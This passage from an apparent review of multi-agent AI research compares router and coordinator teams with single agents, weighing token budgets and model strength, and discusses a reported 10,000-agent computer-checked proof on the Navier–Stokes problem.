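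Adding agents can also make a central coordinator perform worse. *MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a router, a central model that sends parts of a problem to specialist agents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the router, the score on a benchmark of research questions fell from 0.558 with five specialists to 0.491 with ten. A router that had accurate information about its specialists could ignore the new ones, so adding them would never lower its score. This router lacked information about what the new agents were good at and when they were unreliable, a problem that would arise even if the specialists never exchanged messages. Shao and colleagues therefore give the router practice tasks whenever an agent joins, and let it fall back on the old team if the new agent doesn't help.

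### Bigger budgets and stronger models

A team may do better because it coordinates well or because it uses more tokens. Wu and colleagues compared a team with a coordinator and specialized roles to MetaGPT, a system whose agents play the roles of staff at a software company. Their team completed 84% of the required functions and MetaGPT 51%, but their team used four times as many tokens. The gap was much smaller in a comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent that used almost the same number of tokens as their team. There, the team completed 86% and Claude Code 82%. Most of the advantage over MetaGPT may therefore have come from using more tokens.

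Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better result. Paliskara and colleagues used about 5.4 billion tokens to run their public scenarios once in every arrangement with Opus 5. The teams of separate agents that could exchange messages used 3.4 billion of these but generally did worse than the coordinator.

Where a team uses its strongest models can matter too. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams that searched the web. In all three model families, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers. The result comes from only one benchmark, but it suggests that the quality of the workers' searches mattered more there than that of the coordinator's direction.

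Most of these studies used models that were out of date by late 2026. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025, as did Khatua and colleagues, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between teams and single agents may also have changed. Still, Paliskara and colleagues found large gaps with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

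In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

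A team of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs. If each pair exchanged even one 100-token message, the messages would total five billion tokens. The team would therefore have good reason to use small groups, shared files or a hierarchy. Paliskara and colleagues describe the result as the work of many agents "working in concert". That wording suggests that the agents coordinated rather than making 10,000 separate attempts, but it doesn't explain how they divided the problem and combined their results.

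The run doesn't contradict the limit of three or four agents, which assumes that the whole team shares a small, fixed budget. Mathematics also has an advantage over many of the other tasks because a computer can check a proof. Suppose 10,000 agents each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a missing step. At least one would find it 99.995% of the time, and a proof checker could confirm it however many others had failed. In CooperBench, by contrast, one agent's mistake is enough to make the whole team fail.

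We don't know how much of OpenAI's proof came from independent attempts of this kind and how much from agents building on one another's work. To measure how much teamwork helped, researchers would have to compare teams of different sizes using the same model and the same total number of tokens, including a single agent that worked for much longer.
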